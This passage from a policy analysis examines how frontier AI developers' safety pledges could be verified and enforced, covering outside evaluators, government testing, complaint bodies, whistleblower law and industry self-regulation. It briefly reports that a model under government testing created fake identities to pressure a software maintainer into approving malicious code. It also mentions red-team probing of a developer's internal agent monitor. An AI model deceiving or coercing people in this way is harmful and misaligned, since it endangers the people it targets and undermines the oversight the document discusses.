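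The reviews themselves partly answer this objection. METR called Anthropic's case inadequate twice in six months and put its complaint about redactions in the opening paragraph, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

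METR acknowledged in November that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Any of the developers in its pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. A company that expects a bad verdict can therefore easily avoid one. Anthropic's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is reassuring about Anthropic, but it is little evidence about a developer that has never let METR in.

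Consent also affects what happens after an inspection. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. The engineers in Bangladesh, by contrast, go back to check whether the owner has fitted the door.

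### Can governments get in?

Government institutes have more standing than a non-profit, but most also depend on companies to grant them access voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to models before and after release.

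Such access can uncover problems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new security weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. In 2026, while the British institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute made the incident public, and its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny. So a government tester can publish embarrassing findings about a model it had no right to see, but it may be less willing to do so if it fears that the next developer will refuse access.

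Governments could make slightly more use of the Seoul text than they have. It says companies' risk assessments should consider results from "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The US government could name the British institute as such a body, and the American signatories would then have promised to consider its results, though not to give it access.

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint tests, which helps make a developer's results in one country meaningful in another. In the text on Government.nl, the Paris signatories recognised that the network can help make methods and results more comparable and accessible across regions. They also agreed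 to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They did not define "non-sensitive" and gave the network no inspection powers.

The European Union is the clearest exception among the members. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access. The Act sets August 2026 as the start date for these powers. They cover models on the EU market and are meant to check compliance with the Act, not with the Seoul commitments. A model that a company uses only inside its own offices in California may well fall outside them. But the Commission doesn't need the developer's consent to evaluate a model that is covered, and a developer that wants European customers can't withdraw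 partway through.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Factory auditors record fewer violations when the supplier pays them, but the study that found this couldn't assign auditors at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that did, at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The rules there required certain plants to have an outside audit of their pollution, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

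The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which promotes the evaluation of development programmes. Of these, 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then revisited a random selection of the plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year the auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

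Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a polluting plant as compliant. Plants that could no longer rely on a false report then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. This fall was modest compared with the differences between plants, but the researchers had changed only the audits.

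Several parts of the audits changed at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the payment, the random assignment or the rechecks. Anyone copying the scheme should probably copy all of it, which is only partly possible for AI.

A central fund would be fairly easy to set up. Developers could contribute according to how much computing power they use, and someone else could choose the evaluators. A second team could also check the first team's work by rerunning some of its tests or rereading the same internal records. At present, a reader who doubts METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration cannot compare it with a second team's reading of the redacted evidence.

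Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to cover them. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and only a handful of organisations that could assess one competently. Many of the people involved know each other, so assigning evaluators at random would do less to keep them independent of the developers.

The auditors in Gujarat were also measuring something with an agreed unit and a legal limit. An agency could return to the same chimney, repeat the reading and check whether the auditor had fabricated it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal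 capacity. If Cotra is right, two honest evaluators could examine the same model and disagree, and nobody would know which of them was accurate and should get the bonus.

A developer influences its evaluators mainly by controlling what they see, rather than through money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The plants in Gujarat, by contrast, could influence an auditor by threatening to hire someone else. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not stop Anthropic from controlling what METR sees. Only a right of entry would do that, and auditors had one at the plants because the state required the audits.

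### Must the evidence stay secret?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Malicious actors could use some of it, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, defended the November redactions by saying that the redacted details could also show other laboratories how to go faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

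The security reason is strong, because a public description of the gaps in a company's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. The argument about rivals is more awkward. Publishing a faster way to train models may make the race more dangerous, but the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, so the company is badly placed to decide which passages to redact. An outsider can help by checking the redactions. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. In November, METR passed on Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them.

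Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, METR reads in confidence whatever private evidence the company agrees to show it, then publishes a verdict. This meets most of the objections to letting outsiders in, because only a few people see the trade secrets and they are bound by contract, though one of them could later take a job with a competitor. It is less clear whether the arrangement gives the public enough information.

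Cotra, writing six weeks before the November assessment came out, thought it did not. Outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would let companies learn safety methods from each other, and it would bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain less than the companies do from speed. It would also show which evaluators are good. Without it, a company could hire a lenient evaluator whose verdict would look much the same as a strict one's.

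How much readers lose by not seeing a company's files depends on the promise. A competent reviewer could look at the records and say whether a company has a programme to detect insider theft, or whether Anthropic begins pretraining its next model before January, and readers would lose little by not seeing the files themselves. A reviewer could check the division of computing power between safety and capabilities in much the same way, provided that the company and the reviewer agree on what counts as safety work. It is a pity that Anthropic dropped that check, because METR could have published an answer without revealing how the company trains its models.

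Deciding whether the risk from a model is low, or how fast research is accelerating, takes much more judgement. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. From a verdict on such questions, the public can learn what a few well-informed people think, which is useful, but other experts can't tell whether they would have agreed.

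A second confidential reader would help, as the rechecks did in Gujarat, and so would releasing the redacted material once it no longer had commercial value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was willing to accept the redactions in order to get the report at all. But he also wanted Congress to read the full version, and backed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Anthropic would not have chosen Congress as a reader and could not dismiss it, and Congress could still keep the trade secrets unpublished.

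## Who could complain about a broken AI pledge, and what could they obtain?

Under American law, Congress could make Anthropic hand over the full assessment. Most other people who suspect an AI company of breaking a pledge must first explain why the company owes them an answer.

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane described two possible grounds for holding the powerful to account. Under delegation, people with power answer to those who gave it to them, as a chief executive answers to shareholders. Under participation, they answer to the people their decisions affect. In a democracy these are mostly the same people, because citizens choose the government and also live under its laws. They are often different people when a decision has effects abroad. A dangerous OpenAI model could harm a nurse in Lagos as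 badly as it could harm the company's investors, even though she gave the company no money.

In earlier work, Keohane had raised a problem with participation. Companies and governments could hardly decide anything if they had to consult everyone their decisions affect. An AI model that could help someone start an epidemic would affect almost everyone alive, so participation gives billions of people a claim but doesn't settle which of them should pursue it.

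In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein started from the more practical problem that the people a powerful organisation harms are often too poor or too weak to punish it. In what she called "surrogate accountability", a third party acts for them by setting the standard, gathering the evidence or imposing the penalty. The people harmed need not have chosen the surrogate. Rubenstein considered this a second-best arrangement, for cases where they cannot hold the organisation to account themselves.

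### Who has a claim on the companies?

A company's home state has the best formal grounds to complain. The company is incorporated under that state's law, a dangerous model could harm its citizens, and the Seoul signatories promised to share more with their home governments than with the public. But an American official has little reason to pursue a breach whose likely victims live in Indonesia, and may not want to embarrass a successful American company.

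Fellow signatories can appeal to fairness, since each accepted some burden on the understanding that the others would too. They also have the expertise to recognise when a safety report lacks substance. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report, though they spoke for themselves and not their employers. A company that complained formally would benefit if the complaint slowed its rival, so others would give the complaint less weight. A company with gaps in its own record might also stay silent to avoid scrutiny.

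Large customers have a contract and can withhold money. A bank can ask to see a model's safety tests before renewing its contract, while someone using the free version can only stop using it. Employees have the best evidence, although their claim is the least obvious. They may be in no more danger from a model than anyone else, but they can tell a regulator what the public can't find out, so Rubenstein's idea fits them well.

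People in countries that took no part in the summits can claim only that a breach would affect them. Under the participation model of accountability, that is enough to justify a complaint, but they have no contract, no vote and no regulator with power over the company. In practice they depend on someone else to complain for them, usually a campaign group in a rich country.

### The case against self-appointed watchdogs

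In September 2026, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether AI companies were following even their own commitments. The public didn't elect these organisations to speak for it and can't dismiss them if they get it wrong.

This matters most where people might disagree with the group that speaks for them. A farmer in Malawi who lives a day's journey from a doctor might accept some extra risk for a cheap model that can diagnose her child. A Californian foundation that campaigned to keep the model off the market would be overruling her while claiming to protect her, and its donors would have far more influence over it than she would. The worry is plausible because the Future of Life Institute gives companies credit in its index for endorsing its own statement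 on superintelligence.

But a watchdog needs much less authority to check a promise than to decide what the promise should have been. Google itself chose to promise safety evaluations. Anyone can point out that one is missing, and the farmer loses nothing if Google then publishes it. The sixty British parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking its word had no mandate from people outside Britain, but readers could check the accusation against public dates and documents.

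That reply fails once a watchdog starts to bargain. If a company offered to settle a complaint by publishing half of what it had promised, somebody would have to decide whether that was enough. The unions behind the Bangladesh Accord can at least consult their members about such an offer, whereas a campaign group that speaks for humanity has no defined group of people to consult.

### A breach with no victim yet

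Most complaint systems start from an injured person, as ICoCA's does by requiring every complaint to allege harm to an individual.

An AI safety breach may not injure anyone for years, if ever. Suppose a developer releases a model without running a promised test of whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Nobody has suffered if the model is harmless, and even if it is dangerous, the release has slightly raised the chance of an epidemic for everyone, so no single person can show that she is worse off than her neighbours. ICoCA's staff would have to reject such a complaint. By the time somebody could meet the requirement, the epidemic might have begun, and she would still have to show that the model had contributed to it.

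Complaints about AI fit the usual pattern better when the harm falls on an identifiable person. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the privacy group Noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT produced defamatory falsehoods about a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Hjalmar Holmen could point to the false statements about him. ChatGPT appears to have stopped producing them, though he and Noyb worry that the model may still contain them.

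A complaints body could work without this requirement. Workers covered by the Accord can complain about a locked exit before there is a fire, because the standard concerns the building's condition. Regulators can also look into a company's general conduct. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), from an American privacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate how OpenAI develops and releases its products. An AI body could accept a complaint that a company had skipped a test, without asking who was hurt. It would need a way to combine duplicates, since millions of users might send the same complaint.

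*Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Harrison and Wielga, 2023) defines an effective remedy as one that ends the violation and also restores the victim's rights or makes up for the loss. If a broken AI pledge has not yet caused anyone a loss, there is nothing to compensate, so a complainant would want the company to run the promised test, publish the results, or withdraw the model until it had done so. Withdrawal would come too late if the company had already released the model's weights.

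### What complainants obtained from six systems

Harrison and Wielga studied what grievance mechanisms deliver. They identified 26 multistakeholder initiatives with such a mechanism, but 20 of these, including ICoCA, published no details of individual cases. For the other six, they recorded the human rights complaints that each had reported up to a cut-off date in 2020 or 2021, and sorted them by outcome.

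The researchers also interviewed officials from every mechanism. Only two, the RSPO and the Fair Labor Association, published enough information for them to trace complainants whose cases had supposedly led to a remedy. They did 31 interviews about 29 of the two bodies' cases.

| Initiative | Industry | Whom people complain about | Complaints | Decided | Some remedy reported | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
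| Bangladesh Accord | Clothing | Members' suppliers | 2,027 | 711 | 410 | Not reported |
| Fair Wear Foundation | Clothing | Members' suppliers | 433 | 362 | 206 | 6.9 months |
| Fair Labor Association | Clothing | Members' suppliers | 66 | 41 | 17 | 8.4 months |
| RSPO | Palm oil | Members | 39 | 27 | 1 | 22.4 months |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Wood and paper | Members | 8 | 7 | 0 | 17.2 months |
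| Bonsucro | Sugar | Members | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 months |

The clothing initiatives reported some remedy in 41% to 58% of the cases they decided. The other three produced one remedy from 48 complaints, although another twelve of those complaints ended in settlements, whose terms are usually secret.

Harrison and Wielga attribute most of this difference to the kind of company the complaint is about. A factory that ignores a ruling may lose an international buyer, whereas a palm oil company can leave the scheme. In four of the eleven cases that complainants won at the RSPO, the company resigned or sold the disputed plantation to a non-member. The Forest Stewardship Council expelled the company in all six cases that complainants won, and in five of them it then had no leverage over the company.

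A complaint about an AI pledge would resemble the palm oil cases, because the accused company would be the signatory. Publicity also affects how many people use a complaint mechanism. Fair Wear posted its staff's telephone numbers in factories and took calls in local languages, while the Accord handed out booklets at meetings for all workers. The Fair Labor Association publicized its mechanism less and heard mainly from unions, so it received no complaints from China, which has no independent unions.

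The reported remedies were often partial. The Fair Labor Association upheld 25 complaints. The researchers found people with direct knowledge of 19 of them, and confirmed that complainants had received something in 11 cases and nothing in eight. For the other six, the researchers had to accept the association's own account. Fair Wear and the Accord keep complainants' names confidential to protect them from reprisals, so nobody could repeat this check on the two largest totals in the table.

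A Guatemalan factory that closed reportedly paid its workers less than a tenth of what it owed them. Pressure from the association and others led brands including Gap to contribute, which brought the total to nearly half. In the Dominican Republic, a factory rehired six workers it had dismissed for trying to form a union, but less than a year later the union complained that managers were still hostile to its members. The case would have looked like a success from the first complaint alone. For this reason, Harrison and Wielga declined to say how many remedies were effective.

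Most of the complainants interviewed about the Fair Labor Association's complaints process said they would use it again, including some who had gained little. Unions in Turkey and India valued it because their courts and labour ministries were unreceptive. Even a weak complaints body for AI might be useful to people whose governments have no power over the developers.

### Why did the UN criteria make so little difference?

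Under the UN Guiding Principles, an effective grievance mechanism should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. The RSPO, Fair Wear and Bonsucro all said they had revised their procedures to meet these criteria.

The RSPO performs among the best on these criteria, yet it secured one remedy in more than ten years. Bonsucro pays an outside body to handle its complaints, but the funding covers only three rulings a year for an industry with widespread abuses. Harrison and Wielga point out that nobody checks whether an initiative meets the criteria. The criteria also deal mainly with procedure, and a fair procedure does little for a complainant if the company can ignore the result.

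The study doesn't compare results before and after each revision, and Bonsucro's only complaint came before its reform. Fair Wear adopted the same UN criteria and did well, so the criteria may help where somebody already has power over the accused company. An AI complaints body that adopted them without such power would probably do no better than the RSPO.

### Complaints to the OECD's contact points

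The people behind Bonsucro's only complaint alleged that the Thai sugar company Mitr Phol had violently taken land from Cambodian villagers. They first complained in 2011, and the company left Bonsucro. After it rejoined, they complained again in 2016. Bonsucro rejected the complaint because the alleged events happened before the company was a member. The complainants eventually tried elsewhere.

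In March 2019, three human rights groups then complained about Bonsucro itself to the British National Contact Point, a government office like the Italian one that received the complaint about RINA. There are such offices in 52 countries. In 2022 the British office found that Bonsucro had breached the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies by readmitting Mitr Phol without proper checks. It did not fault Bonsucro's grievance mechanism. The two sides resumed talks in January 2025 and later reported an agreement on the underlying dispute.

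Anyone from any country can complain to a contact point about a company that operates in or from the contact point's country. Staff first decide whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, they offer to mediate and then publish a final statement, usually with recommendations. Some contact points also rule on whether the company followed the guidelines, but none can impose a fine.

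The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports that these offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. Individuals filed 71% of the complaints. The offices closed 56 cases, including 26 that they rejected at the first stage. The other 30 led to seven agreements and seven rulings, and every ruling went against the company. The average case took 29 months, although the recommended limit is 12 to 14.

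The offices planned follow-ups for sixteen of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they followed up on the recommendations in only six cases. Of those six, companies had fully carried out the recommendations in two and ignored them in two. In the other two, the office reported what both sides said and drew no conclusion.

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, analyses the complaints that communities and non-profits bring. It counted three agreements through the offices in 2024 and one outside them. Its *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) credits many complaints with changing business practices or contributing to a remedy, but finds that performance varies by country. It concludes that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly and that governments need to pass binding rules.

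The information and communication sector, which includes AI companies, accounted for 13 of the complaints in 2025. None of the individual cases that the OECD describes concerns a frontier developer, and nobody appears to have used the system to challenge a safety pledge. The nearest example is a complaint against Uber. In May 2025, more than four years after drivers complained, the Dutch office found that the company had failed to meet the guidelines on drivers' pay, consulting drivers and how it blocks their accounts, partly because of the risks of automated decisions.

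A complaint about a safety pledge is possible in principle. The guidelines cover disclosure and the checks a company should make for harm, and in 2026 the OECD adopted guidance on how those checks apply to AI. A complainant could cite the pledge as evidence of what the company considered prudent. China isn't part of the system, but Z.ai could face a complaint in any participating country where it operates, since the French office ruled against Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean retailer that sells in France. The delay would be a bigger problem, because after 29 months most developers would have replaced the model in question several times.

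### Where can staff and the public report a problem?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter pointing out that ordinary whistleblower rules protected people who reported illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

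California's SB 53, which has required developers to publish safety information since January 2026, partly fills the gap. A large developer now breaks state law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, any employee who reports such a breach to the authorities therefore has legal protection. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and brief the board every quarter.

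Protection is narrower for an employee who warns of a danger when the company has broken no law. It covers only staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause over $1 billion in damage. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers rely on both for safety testing. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify.

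A company that retaliates against an employee faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee's right to sue for damages is a more serious threat. SB 53 also shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer, which matters because motives are hard to prove. For example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

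The public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services but will learn little in return. Reports from companies and employees go to the governor and legislature, sometimes with trade secrets removed. CalMatters (2025) noted that nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request. The office's first summary is due in 2027.

These arrangements may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal law that would override state AI laws. Several federal proposals would protect whistleblowers, and the strongest would cover anyone in the industry who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed any of them.

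The European Union protects a wider group of insiders. It opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a developer. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists contractors, shareholders and board members among them. Legal protection against retaliation followed in August 2026, with the same territorial limits as the Paris Call's promise to whistleblowers.

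Members of the public have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but they can't use it to complain about the duties of general-purpose model developers, which include safety evaluations. The Commission reserves those complaints for businesses that build their own products on the model. A business must give its name, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused developer can see the file. A small company that depends on OpenAI's models might well decide not to complain.

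### An unpublished safety test

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the Seoul commitments and promised in its safety framework to publish its tests for biological risk. One test goes badly. The company decides the test was flawed, releases the model in America and Europe, and leaves the result out of its safety report. A complaint could go to several places.

| Recipient | Who could complain | Evidence it could demand | What it could order |
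|---|---|---|---|
| The company's internal channel | Safety staff, anonymously | Whatever managers or directors ask for | Whatever managers or directors decide |
| UK government, keeper of the Seoul list | Anyone | None | Nothing |
| US National Contact Point | Anyone | None; it relies on what each side offers | Nothing; it can mediate and recommend |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | No clear power | No clear power |
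| California's attorney general | Anyone, with protection for employees | Documents and testimony | Nothing directly; a court could impose up to $1 million per violation |
| European Commission | Businesses that use the model, or insiders | Documents and access to the model | Fines, safety measures or withdrawal from the EU market |

A safety researcher at the company would have the best chance. She could use the internal channel first and go to the attorney general if the answers were poor. The omission might count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or as a failure to follow the framework. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. If he declined, she could not bring that case herself, although she could sue if the company punished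 her for speaking up. A penalty would not necessarily make the test result public.

If a contractor had run the test, he would have no protection under SB 53. He could write anonymously to the European Commission, but the company might guess it was him if few people knew the result.

A French business that uses the model could complain to the Commission under its own name. It would have to supply enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach, but its only evidence might be a report that omits a test. The Commission could then demand that test from the developer. However, the AI Act requires developers to run such evaluations and reduce serious risks, not to publish every result. Officials might read the test, find the safeguards adequate and close the case, even though the developer had broken its public promise.

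A teacher in Nairobi could use neither of the European channels open to the business and the contractor. Kenya has no National Contact Point, so she would complain to the American one. The company could refuse to take part, as companies did in 39% of the 2025 cases that ended without agreement. After about two years, she might obtain a published recommendation. Nobody would have to show her the test, whereas the arbitrators in the .africa dispute made ICANN produce its internal documents.

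She would also have to know that the test existed. Unless the researcher or the contractor told somebody, neither the teacher nor the French business would have any reason to complain.

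## Would expulsion cost an AI company anything?

Suppose the other signatories learned of the missing test and expelled the company. It would still have its model, its computers and its customers. Whether expulsion mattered to the company would depend on what membership had been worth to it.

### Voluntary clubs

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski developed a theory of this for programmes in which companies promise to pollute less than the law allows. They started from what economists call a club good. A golf course is an example, because many members can enjoy it at once but the club can keep everyone else out. A programme's good name is similar. Members accept costs, such as cleaner equipment, and in return can use the name to show customers, investors and regulators that they are cleaner than their competitors.

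*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) divides a club's rules into standards, which set what members must do, and "swords", which enforce the standards through outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. If the swords are weak, a company can join and enjoy the reputation without meeting the standards. Once enough members do this, outsiders stop trusting the name, and members who do meet the standards lose the benefit too. Strict standards make the name worth more but put companies off joining.

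AI pledges offer members very little that outsiders lack. If a pledge persuades legislators to hold off on regulating, a developer that never signed benefits as much as one that did. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, noted that companies can likewise enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. A signatory gets some good publicity that others don't, but most of it comes on the day of signing, and the company keeps it whatever it does next.

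A proper club could still have one advantage over separate company policies, because its rules are harder to change. The International Organization for Standardization approves a standard only if two-thirds of the members who worked on it and three-quarters of all members voting agree. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each loosened their own promises without needing any competitor or critic to agree. But a club that can block a weaker standard may also be able to impose a stricter one, and Potoski and Prakash point out that companies may not join for fear of this.

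### When does it pay to keep a promise?

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if the cost of doing so, *C*, is less than the punishment it can expect for breaking it. The expected punishment is the chance of being punished, *p*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L*, so the condition is *C* < *p* × *L*. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Company and promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Expected punishment | Does it pay to keep it? |
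|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority: revoke faulty certificates on time | $2 million | 80% | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Security firm: train guards and record complaints, when clients ignore membership | $300,000 | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | No |
| The same firm, when its main client requires membership | $300,000 | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| AI developer: publish a safety report on time | $2 million | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
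| AI developer: delay a dangerous model by three months | $2 billion | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | No |

A certificate authority has a strong reason to keep its promises, because anyone can see a breach and the browser makers can end its business. Entrust broke its promises anyway, perhaps because the browser makers had forgiven it once and it expected them to forgive it again. Whether a company keeps its promises depends on how likely it thinks punishment is.

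The security firm is no more likely to be caught in the third row than in the second, but a single client gives it more to lose.

The AI developer faces the same punishment for breaking either promise, and it is large enough to deter only breaking the cheaper one. Even certain detection would raise the expected punishment for skipping the delay to only $100 million. At the original 50% chance of detection, the punishment would have to exceed $4 billion before the delay made financial sense. Better monitoring would therefore help a good deal with promises to publish, but could not by itself make a company keep a promise to stop. This roughly matches the actual record, in which the largest developers have mostly published the documents they promised but have rewritten their promises to pause.

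The condition leaves out many reasons a company might act safely, including conviction. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 and delayed a training run in November 2026, although nobody could have punished it if it had done neither. Its managers may have thought these were the right decisions. Staff can also harm a company that breaches a commitment by quitting, since its best safety researchers are hard to replace.

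A damaged reputation hurts an expelled company only if somebody acts on it. Potoski and Prakash warn that people who say they care about good conduct may leave others to reward it. Investors may also punish companies that stay out of a programme without rewarding those that join. But a broken promise can do damage that is hard to measure, such as making legislators less willing to believe the next one.

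A company may also break a promise because it doesn't know how to keep it. A small developer might be unable to hire the engineers it needs to protect its model weights, and expelling it would not help it hire them.

### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

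King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme designed much like the Seoul commitments. It had more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and reported on its own progress. The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

King and Lenox could check the results because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They used records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility with others of its size and type.

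Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, since they suffer most when the industry has a bad reputation. But members also tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly.

The finding that members improved more slowly is the weaker one. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, although few companies joined or left during the period, so this check was not very informative. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years, so a trade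 association could have pointed to impressive progress even if its programme had caused none of it.

In a 2003 comparison of voluntary trade association programmes, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash found that some attracted environmental leaders and others attracted laggards. They argued that a credible threat of expulsion helps to keep the laggards out. A company that plans to break the rules has less reason to join a programme that might publicly expel it.

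The chemical association later added one of the missing enforcement measures by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

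These results count against the idea that a weak club needs only an auditor, though they don't prove that certification achieved nothing. The certifiers mainly check management systems, as ICoCA's do, and a plant can improve its procedures without replacing the equipment that pollutes. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, whose emissions may have fallen just as much.

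### Can anyone expel an AI company?

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent to the chemical association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to share safety research and information about threats. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets fairly demanding requirements for joining. An applicant must be able to build or deploy frontier models, acknowledge publicly that they pose risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment" and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

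Those criteria cover only admission and include no rule for removing a member that stops meeting them, such as one that withdraws its guidelines or stops supporting outside evaluations. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the member companies have representatives on the board and fund the organisation through fees. An expulsion would therefore probably mean competitors voting out a company that helps fund the organisation. The expelled company would lose access to workshops and shared information, but most of its customers would not notice.

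No one is authorized to remove a signatory from the Seoul or Paris lists. A British official could delete a name from the Seoul web page, but the Seoul text provides no grounds or procedure for doing so, and no one is officially responsible for maintaining the Paris list. A poor record under one pledge does not prevent a company from signing another. Mistral joined the Paris Call after missing its Seoul deadline.

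A body with more power may be created. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with help from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator would resemble FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

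Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The reports did not describe what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

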